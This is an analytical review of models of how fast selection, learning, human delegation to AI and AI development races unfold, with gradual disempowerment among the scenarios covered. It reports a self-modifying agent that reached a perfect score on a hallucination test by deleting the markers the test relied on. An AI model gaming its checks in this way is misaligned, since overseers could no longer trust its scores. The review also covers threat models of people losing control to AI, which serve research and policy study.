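The lower rows assume that a short cycle has as much effect as a long one. A 5 per cent chance of failure per generation means an average of one failure every ten years if generations last six months, but two or three a year if they last a week. If instead a weekly cycle brought only a twenty-sixth of the failures of a six-month cycle, and helping reduced growth by only a twenty-sixth as much, the favoured mix would hardly change, but the growth advantage per cycle would also fall to about a twenty-sixth of its size. Selection would then take roughly 300 to 1,100 years again. Releasing models more often speeds up selection only if it widens the yearly differences in growth between lineages.

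What developers pass on also matters. A copy that someone starts for one task and deletes an hour later isn't a new generation in any useful sense if its success doesn't affect which models get copied next. In their companion paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao define a generation more loosely, as an improvement cycle for a model or agent. For an agent that rewrites its own code, such a cycle could be much shorter than the time between model releases.

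### Why learning removes the delay

The companion paper examines how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The chance that the first action succeeds rises permanently from 40 per cent to 60 per cent. The same action succeeds for everyone in a generation, so a lineage that always chooses the likelier action dies out the first time that action fails. The lineage that grows fastest over time chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time. In the main example, one individual in 10,000 already does this, while the rest still choose the first action 40 per cent of the time.

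Lo and Zhao count the generations until the growth lost to poor behaviour falls to 1 per cent of its initial level, which gives the figures of 145, 22 and about six mentioned earlier. They also derive the long-run rate at which this loss shrinks.

| Mechanism | What changes | Long-run rate | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Shares of fixed types | 2Δ | 0.16 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn and pass on what they learned | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.21 |
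| Agent-directed | Individuals also test variants of themselves | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 |

Here Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted lineage (about 8 per cent a generation in the example), λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes each generation (10 per cent in the example), and G is the average gain from the best variant tested.

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are close, yet one process takes more than six times as long as the other. Most of the difference comes from the seed penalty, the delay for rare types described earlier. The penalty is roughly ln(1/q₀)/Δ, where q₀ is the type's starting share. A type that starts as one individual in 10,000 is delayed by about 114 generations, and each further tenfold reduction in the starting share adds 28 more.

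Learning avoids this delay because the other 9,999 individuals change their own behaviour instead of being replaced by a fitter lineage. They would do so even if nobody had the right behaviour at the start. If they close a tenth of the gap each generation, a tenth of it is left after 22 generations. The lost growth depends on roughly the square of the gap, so it falls to a hundredth of its initial value. But if they close only 1 per cent of the gap each generation, they need 223 generations, which is no improvement on selection.

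Under agent-directed evolution, an individual also generates variants of itself, keeps the one that an evaluator rates best, and then learns as before. Each variant in the example closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. Adaptation takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. Each added variant helps less because none can close more than half the gap. Searching in parallel can still save a lot of calendar time. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents working at once reached a solution in about 88 hours.

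### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

Learning and search move behaviour towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Suppose an evaluator rewards choosing the first action 55 per cent of the time, when 60 per cent is best. Lo and Zhao's results imply that the population approaches 55 per cent as quickly as it would have approached 60, and that testing more variants gets it there sooner. Its scores improve throughout. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

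Selection eventually corrects the error in this model, because the few individuals who choose correctly leave more descendants. But their advantage over the 55 per cent group is only about 0.5 per cent a generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they need about 1,800 generations to become as numerous as the rest. With six-month generations, the population would take about 900 years to correct an error that developed in about three years. A smaller error in the target would take longer to correct.

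"Correct" here means whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which may not be what people want. If developers train their systems for market success alone, they can reach an end state in a few cycles that selection would take centuries to produce. But retraining can also work against selection. Suppose that self-directed instances gain 5 per cent a generation on aligned ones, and that developers turn a tenth of the self-directed instances into aligned ones each generation. The self-directed share then falls by at least 5 per cent a generation, whatever the initial mix. This works only while developers can still retrain the instances and tell which ones are aligned.

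## Models of people and institutions handing decisions to AI

Developers can retrain misbehaving AI systems only while people still make the important decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people, for example as workers and taxpayers. Once AI can do the same work, an organisation that keeps people involved is slower and has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it either falls behind its rivals or drops its people too. Voting and consumer choice then have less effect, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests. Losing influence in one area also reduces people's influence in others. For example, people without wages have less money to spend on politics.

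Kulveit and colleagues give no rate for any of this. They expect AI to speed up cultural change and leave open whether there are tipping points beyond which people couldn't regain their influence.

The argument relies on selection and imitation. Suppose half of all companies (by size) require a person to approve every major decision, and this slows their growth by 2 percentage points a year. If no company changes its policy, those that require approval would take about 230 years to shrink to 1 per cent of the market. But managers at these companies could drop the requirement within a year or two of seeing rivals do better. If there is a tipping point, the date that matters is when people reach it, which may be long before the process has finished.

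### A threshold for people who rely on AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled one person who does many similar tasks and can hand any share of them to an AI. She improves with practice, forgets when the AI does the work, and delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does. Skill and delegation both run from 0 to 1:

change in skill = skill × (1 − skill) × (gain from practice − loss from disuse)

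change in delegation = κ × delegation × (1 − delegation) × (her expected error − the AI's expected error)

The gain from practice is the share of tasks she does herself times her distance from perfect skill. The loss from disuse is the share she delegates times her current skill times Δ, which sets how fast she forgets. κ sets how fast she changes her habits. Expected error is the square of her distance from perfect skill.

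If she always delegates the same share, her skill settles at a single level. With Δ at 2 and 30 per cent of tasks delegated, that level is 0.54. But if she adjusts her delegation to the results, there are two stable outcomes: perfect skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A threshold separates the starting points that lead to each. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, whose skill is a, the threshold is:

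delegated share = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δ·a)

With the paper's default values (a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3), this threshold is one third. A person who starts by delegating 33 per cent of her tasks ends up delegating none, while one who starts at 34 per cent ends up delegating all of them. In Lo and Zhao's selection model, by contrast, an AI population moves towards the same favoured mix wherever it starts.

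The early course of a person's skill therefore matters more than how long it takes to converge. At the start, the second person could keep her skill by delegating one percentage point less. Her distance from the threshold doubles about every two units of time, so after six units she would have to delegate about six points less, even though her skill may still be far from its final level. If someone with a skill of 0.4 delegates everything, her skill halves in less than two units but takes about 51 units to fall to 0.01.

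Better AI lowers the threshold and also hides the damage for longer. The last column of the table shows how long someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI would take to overtake the AI. Until then, a similar person who delegates may still get better results.

| AI's skill | Threshold for an equally skilled person | Time for an unaided learner to overtake the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 per cent | 0.7 units |
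| 0.8 | 11 per cent | 5 units |
| 0.9 | 5 per cent | 11 units |
| 0.99 | 0.5 per cent | 103 units |

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the learner who works without AI always does better in the end. This result depends on their assumption that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill, and so eventually beats any imperfect AI. If an AI is better than any human can become, delegating gives better results for ever, although the person still loses the ability to work without it.

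The model's steps have no fixed length in calendar time. In its worked example, which uses invented data, delegation rises from 20 to 38 per cent and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over three steps. Those steps could be three weeks or three school years. Huang and Vishnoi also consider ways to move the threshold, such as making people count a small penalty each time they delegate. A penalty of 0.05, on the same scale as the errors, would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with 0.7.

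### Ways of using AI that spread by copying

A person's choice also depends on what others are doing. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who learn a skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and these raise the standard for the next generation. AI reduces the average copying error but makes people's results more alike, so fewer exceed the original. "Complement" users take suggestions from AI and do the work themselves, while "substitute" users let it do most of the work.

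In the main comparison, complement use cuts the average error by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while substitute use halves both. Each strategy starts with 10 per cent of its own population. They spread at almost the same speed, with complement use marginally faster. The substitute population has the higher median skill at first, but the complement population overtakes it after 18 generations. An approximate formula shows why:

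gain in average skill per generation = −(average error) + spread × (0.577 + ln N)

With an average error of 1 and a spread of 0.5, skill rises by 2.74 per generation without AI, by 2.76 if everyone uses AI as a complement, and by only 1.37 if everyone uses it as a substitute.

When complement users and substitute users share one population, substitute use takes over because it gives the better average result in every generation. Complement use can win only if people belong to groups and mostly copy members of their own group. In one simulation with three groups, it became dominant when 85 per cent of encounters were reserved for members of the same group. In separate runs with different settings, that share had to exceed 90 per cent. With weaker boundaries between groups, complement use sometimes rose for a while before substitute use displaced it.

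The boundaries slow the spread of substitute use, which gives the complement groups time to build skills that outsiders want to copy. The speed of copying between groups therefore determines which strategy wins and how soon. Boundaries strong enough to do this are probably rare in fields where people publish their work online.

A generation here is one round of learning. Eighteen generations take a year and a half if musicians copy one another's songs every month, and 90 years if each apprentice trains for five years. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI might shorten each round, and that better AI might arrive before progress stalls. They also say that the older model of cultural learning they build on lacks strong empirical support.

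### Institutions that lose the ability to decide

Only one of these models runs in calendar years. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, considers governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slower risks. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive in a crisis, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Experts who could have challenged those decisions leave or lose practice, which makes further delegation more attractive. Capacity, meaning the ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend, follows this equation:

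next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo estimates that capacity falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years. With slower loss this takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster loss it takes 8 to 12. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions and guaranteed attention to high-impact problems together extend the main estimate to 25 to 35 years. Protected budgets for prevention extend it to about 38 years.

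These dates depend heavily on where the point of no return lies. If a government delegates everything and its capacity goes unused, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, reaching half its starting level in under four years and a tenth in about twelve. The equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. If training restored 5 per cent of the original capacity each year, capacity would level off at about 29 per cent even with full delegation, which might or might not be enough to recover from.

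The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo cites a study of British prison privatisation for a loss of about 8 per cent a year. Sahoo also supports a yearly rate of 10 to 15 per cent with an experiment in which people's ability to correct AI decisions fell by that much each month. A monthly fall of that size compounds to 72 to 86 per cent a year.

Sahoo also tests the idea against American federal spending on prevention, which by the paper's count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. At that rate of decline, about 2.8 per cent a year, capacity would take 80 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level. The paper also describes the change as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent more than $6 trillion in 2024. The figure of 15 to 20 years is best read as an illustration.

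### Whether people would respond in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. He concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues and on a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in a related model of AI improving itself, assume "no external disruptions" other than limited resources.

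Jedlička expects organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ. These differences could work like the group boundaries in Zhong and colleagues' model, as long as governments don't copy whichever country is growing fastest.

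Jedlička gives no speeds for these reactions either, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A movement that needs ten years to change the law would succeed in time under Sahoo's main estimate but might be too late under the faster one. Jedlička does suggest that the response could come early, because people may act on the expectation of advanced AI before it arrives. He calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity".

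Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from powerful AI. He thinks moderate misalignment would probably not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on it for years. They would either fix it or be so misaligned that they made little progress. His argument is persuasive if harm is visible early and reversible, but weaker if there is a threshold like the one in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where better AI hides the loss of skill for longer and makes that loss harder to avoid.

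Davidson also questions how strong the pressure to give up control is. He argues that there are few leading countries and AI companies, and that with truthful AI advisers their leaders could see the danger and agree to avoid it. He guesses that, if developers have solved alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

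He then describes a version he finds more convincing, with about 20 frontier AI companies in several rival blocs. People who want truthful AI deploy less of it and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Some adopt more convenient beliefs to keep up. He gives no growth rates, so the shift could take years or centuries.

### Whether AIs on subsistence wages could become rich

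Davidson argues that people can keep their economic power after losing their wages, because some of them will still own capital. Even if AIs are paid, competition between copies may push their wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax anything above that. Income from capital would then give people control over what the economy produces and far more spending power than AIs have. He accepts that this wealth might belong to very few people.

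One reader replied that monkeys aren't safe from human domination just because humans might breed themselves into poverty. Davidson answered that AIs at subsistence would spend everything on the computers they run on, so they couldn't save. Nothing in the human economy exists to serve monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still serve human customers. The reader objected that, by the same reasoning, companies couldn't grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs for a while, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, but thought they might come close.

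Both are right, but about different periods, because an AI can save only until its wage falls to the Malthusian limit. Suppose an AI that may own property starts by earning ten times its running cost, and its wage halves every two years. Its wage would only just cover its running cost after between six and seven years, and by then it could have saved enough to run for about 19 more. If it invested those savings at 5 per cent a year, the income would pay for nearly all of its running costs indefinitely. If its wage halved every month instead, it could save enough for less than ten months. Copies made later would save less in either case, and an AI that can't own property would save nothing, because its earnings would go to its owner.

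## AI race models that describe only the final state

Davidson hoped that the leaders of a few AI companies would see a shared danger and agree to avoid it. Most models of AI races instead assume that each developer decides alone, and calculate how much safety work is left once no developer has a reason to change course. The best-known models don't include how long developers take to reach that point.

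### One choice and no clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

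In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety, the runner-up would gain by taking enough risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

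The table gives the average chance of disaster, from the paper's formulas, when the maximum capability is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
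| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are close have a strong reason to neglect safety. The race is safer when skill matters more. Raising the maximum capability from 1 to 2 lowers the figures in the top row to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and if skill matters enough, a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

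The teams in the model choose their safety levels once, and the race ends without any time passing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, therefore call it a "static" game. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same levels by cutting safety a little at a time in response to one another, but they don't model those cuts.

We can add the intermediate steps for the case in the top left of the table. Suppose both teams start at complete safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level. Safety then falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.70, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, towards a final level of 0.50. These five replies cover most of the distance. They would take five months if a team needs a month to change its testing, and five years if it needs a year. A team that works out the final level in advance can move directly to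 it.

### What can raise the floor

In that model, only the teams' own fear of disaster limits the cuts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability law and customers make those companies pay for their own safety failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. They argued that these pressures are weaker in AI, because neither customers nor regulators can easily tell how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

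An example with invented payoffs shows how such pressures work. A company gets 3 if it and its rival both develop responsibly, 0 if only it does, 4 if only it cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Cutting corners gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. If fines and lost customers reduce the 4 to 2, responsible development has the higher expected payoff as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be responsible too. If penalties also reduce the 1 to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third. Askell and colleagues add that companies can help themselves by building trust, since a company has more reason to cooperate if it expects others to.

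Some of these remedies, such as lawsuits and lost sales, come only after a product has done harm, so they may be too slow if AI improves very quickly or one company gets years ahead. Fast progress also gives companies fewer chances to build trust or to punish a rival that cheats. But Askell and colleagues point out that the race may have no finish line, and that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. If being first is worth little, companies have much less reason to cut corners.

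### Short races and long ones

The length of the race is central to the 2020 model that Lo and Zhao cite. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the first version of that model, in which pairs of developers race to complete W development steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c each time. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s times as fast (s is a speed here, not a growth advantage). Each round, the two share an income b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they tie.

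If someone exposes a developer's unsafe work, the developer earns nothing that round. An unsafe developer may also lose all its winnings to a setback, with probability p_r if it is always unsafe and proportionally less if it is unsafe only some of the time.

In the main examples, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. Han and colleagues compare b, the income per round, with B/W, the prize divided by the length of the race. The two are equal when W is 2,500. In what they call the early regime, such as a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a round and income hardly matters. In the late regime, such as a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers care about income.

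In the early regime, two safe developers tie and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also tie, and they finish s times as fast, but each keeps its half only if it avoids a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mixture of rivals, a safe developer gets half a prize from one kind and nothing from the other. An unsafe developer gets half from one and a whole prize from the other, or three times as much, and gets it s times as fast. Safe play therefore spreads through the population only if:

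p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, these limits on the setback risk are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and is better for the developers. Above 0.78, safe play spreads and is better for them. In between, unsafe play spreads even though it leaves every developer worse off. The table shows the average payoff per round when the setback risk is 0.6, the race has 100 steps, and unsafe work has a 50 per cent chance of exposure each round.

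| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | 60.5 | 30.6 |

An unsafe developer does better against either kind of rival, yet two unsafe developers get much less than two safe ones.

The zone between the limits grows with the number of competitors. With N developers, the upper limit is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. It rises to about 0.95 for six developers, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. The lower limit stays at 0.33, but it counts only the developers' own payoffs. If unsafe AI also harmed the public, safety would be the better outcome at some risks below 0.33 too.

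In the late regime, developers can instead lose earnings by being too safe. Han and colleagues include a conditional type that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. If nobody ever exposes unsafe work, this type beats unsafe developers whenever the setback risk is above 0.25, but developers would all earn more by being unsafe until the risk reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between those values. The conditional type makes little difference in a short race because it falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

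Several later papers change one part of these models. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers give up some of their own payoff to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. Punishment usually reduces unsafe play more than rewards do, but very effective punishment, unlike rewards, also discourages risks that would have been worth taking. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts developers in networks where a few have many more connections than the rest. This makes unsafe play less common in short races, and making a few of the best-connected developers permanently safe reduces it further. Bova and colleagues extend the 2013 model by having the winner promise to give away part of its prize. If it gives half to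 causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, enmity in effect halves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a short version of the race. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticises most such models for assuming that the winner takes everything and for leaving out the social setting.

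### The second clock

W measures the length of one race. The results depend on a second process with its own clock, in which 100 developers play such races again and again and copy whoever does well. At each step, one developer picks another at random and compares their average payoffs. It adopts the other's strategy with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more the other developer earns, and β measures how strongly payoffs affect the decision. When β is zero, the decision is random, with even odds. Very occasionally, a developer tries a new strategy at random. The frequencies Han and colleagues report are a stationary distribution, which is the long-run fraction of time a random process spends in each state.

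In the early regime, the race has to be short for the prize to matter so much, yet developers have unlimited time to copy one another. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to know only whether the race will end early or late, not exactly when. That is right for the stationary distribution, but a single real race might end before most developers have changed strategy.

How long the population needs to settle depends on how often developers reconsider their policies. The simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues ran for 1,000 rounds of reconsideration in simple populations and 10,000 in the networks with highly connected developers. If AI companies reconsider their policies every four months, roughly once per major model, those runs represent about 330 and 3,300 years. The simulations may have settled long before they stopped, but their length wasn't chosen to match a real race.

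Han and colleagues also assume that new strategies are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), if a strategy with no advantage does take over, it needs about as many generations as the population has members. With 100 developers and a four-month generation, that is about 33 years. Strategies with a large advantage spread much faster, but they still can't start spreading until somebody tries them.

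A real race would probably end while its starting point still mattered. *When the mean is not enough* (Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla, 2015) explains that a population whose members rarely experiment often settles in two stages. It first approaches a result that depends on how it started, and only much later drifts to the stationary distribution, which is the same for every starting point. If the race ends during the first stage, how many developers were careful at the start could matter more than the long-run frequencies.

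### Six laboratories

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived an equation that gives the speed of this copying. For a large population it is:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2)

Here x is the share of developers who are unsafe, Δ is how much more they earn than safe ones, and t is time, measured in average chances to revise per developer. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the payoff gap grows. If the gap is constant, x follows the same S-shaped curve as under selection, with the tanh term in place of the growth advantage. The log-odds of unsafe play therefore rise by at most 1 per revision, however large the gap.

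If one of six laboratories is unsafe at the start and the tanh term is 0.5, the odds must rise from 1/5 to 5 before five of the six are unsafe. That is an increase of ln(25), or about 3.2, in the log-odds, which takes 6.4 revisions, or 26 months at one revision every four months.

| Time between revisions | tanh term 0.25 | tanh term 0.5 | tanh term 1 (the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 13 months | 6 months | 3 months |
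| Four months | 4.3 years | 26 months | 13 months |
| One year | 13 years | 6.4 years | 3.2 years |

A value of 0.5 is reasonable for the short race in the earlier payoff table. With Han and colleagues' β of 0.1, the term rises from 0.56 when one developer in six is unsafe to 0.86 when five in six are. That increase in unsafe developers takes about 4.5 revisions, or 18 months. Going from 1 per cent unsafe to 99 per cent takes about 14 revisions, or nearly five years.

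Whether that is fast enough to matter depends on when the race ends. With the term at 0.5 and a revision every four months, the unsafe share rises from 17 per cent to 47 per cent after one year, 80 per cent after two and 99 per cent after four. A one-year race would therefore end with roughly half the laboratories still careful, even though almost all of them could be unsafe in the stationary distribution for the same payoffs.

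The equation is a rough approximation for six laboratories because it treats the unsafe share as a smooth quantity and leaves out chance. The full version in Traulsen and colleagues includes a random term that is larger for smaller populations. When half of six laboratories are unsafe, copying raises the unsafe share by about 12 percentage points per revision on average, while chance typically moves it by about 20 points in either direction. With 100 laboratories, chance typically moves it by about 5 points.

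We can also calculate the six-laboratory case exactly, one switch at a time. If the tanh term stays at 0.5, the single unsafe laboratory's approach has a one in three chance of dying out before it reaches five laboratories. Otherwise it gets there in about five revisions on average, or 20 months. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that two common versions of the copying rule differ in speed by a factor of two.

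### Acting before anyone has won

All these times rest on the assumption that laboratories can see who is doing better. In the model, a laboratory's payoff is its average over a whole race, including the prize. Laboratories in the middle of their first race can compare only their income so far, because nobody has won the prize yet.

That makes a large difference in the example. With a 50 per cent chance of exposure each round, an unsafe laboratory earns 1.2 a round against a safe rival, where a safe one would earn 1. But against an unsafe rival, an unsafe laboratory earns 1.5 and a safe one 1.8. If laboratories copied each other based only on this income, unsafe play would never rise above 40 per cent.

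If nobody ever exposes unsafe work, unsafe laboratories earn 1.4 more a round whatever their rivals do. At a β of 0.1, it would then take 46 revisions, or about 15 years, for unsafe laboratories to go from one in six to five in six. At a β of 1, which Cimpeanu and colleagues use, it would take only about five revisions. The speed depends heavily on how sensitive companies are to small differences in income, and that sensitivity is an input to the model.

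A laboratory that cuts safety work early in a short race is therefore probably acting on what it expects its rivals to do. This strategic response can be much faster than imitation. If all six laboratories expect the others to cut their testing, all six can cut theirs at their next revision, within four months. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can base their safety spending on what they believe others are spending, so a false rumour could start the cuts.

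Foresight can also help laboratories stop the race, as Carlsmith suggested about contests in general, because they can see before the first cut that each would end up with 30.6 a round instead of 51.

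## AI race models that run in calendar time

When developers act on foresight, the relevant speeds are how quickly each one detects its rivals' actions, how quickly it reacts, and how quickly safety research advances. Several economic models published in 2026 include at least one of these.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race that lasts 18 months, which is too short for selection to change market shares much. Careless developers who start with 1 per cent of the market and have a growth advantage of 10 per cent a month would have less than 6 per cent of it by the end.

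### How the takeoff model works

The race covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Capability is an index that rises from 0 to 1 in that time. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and it divides this compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Progress follows this equation:

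change in capability per month = productivity of research × √(research share × compute)

Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as better models help with the research. A laboratory that spends half its compute on research finishes in 18 months and covers the second half of the index in the last three months.

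Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model:

monthly hazard = (danger of having a model this capable + danger of training a better one × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If a laboratory spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety, S rises by about 1.03 a year, so a year's delay cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. The delay also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's main example, the lower hazard outweighs the longer exposure, so going slower is safer.

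In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose one research share for the whole period. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three would have earned. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for all three laboratories to maximize their combined payoff.

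| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| The same, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7 per cent | 30 months | 47 per cent |

The common rule cuts the research share more than 800-fold, yet the takeoff period becomes less than four times as long, because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, a laboratory that follows the rule uses more than three times as much research compute as a racing laboratory starts with. If chip factories couldn't sustain that growth for nearly six years, the same research share would cause a much longer delay.

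### Why the laboratories race

A laboratory will accept another month of delay if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount it requires a hurdle, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazards added up. For a racing laboratory it is:

hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If N is 3, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under the common rule, the hurdle equals r, or 0.25 per cent a month, because a delay for everyone doesn't change who wins.

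The laboratories therefore go faster than they would under the common rule because they are in a contest for the prize and because each ignores the losses its speed could cause the other two. How much each cause contributes depends on which we remove first. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first start to count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

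If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the figures become 69, 20 and 44 per cent, and the contest is on average the smaller cause.

### Where the 18 months comes from

The 18 months is an input, because Gan fixed the length of a full-speed takeoff and then chose κ so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model shows how much slower progress would be under a common rule if a race took 18 months, but it does not predict that a race will take that long.

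The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project. The project gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff.

If a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose a research share of one half. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so a laboratory avoids more danger by passing quickly through each level of capability. At the original value of κ, the laboratories race harder than before. With a 12-month takeoff, they put 95 per cent of their compute into research and finish in 9.4 months. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period, which Gan cites, run from 9 to 18 months.

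Longer takeoffs cause fewer problems. If a takeoff at full speed would last 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent.

The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because the laboratories would then put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for arriving first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, though a full-speed race should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

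### More laboratories, open publication and restraint

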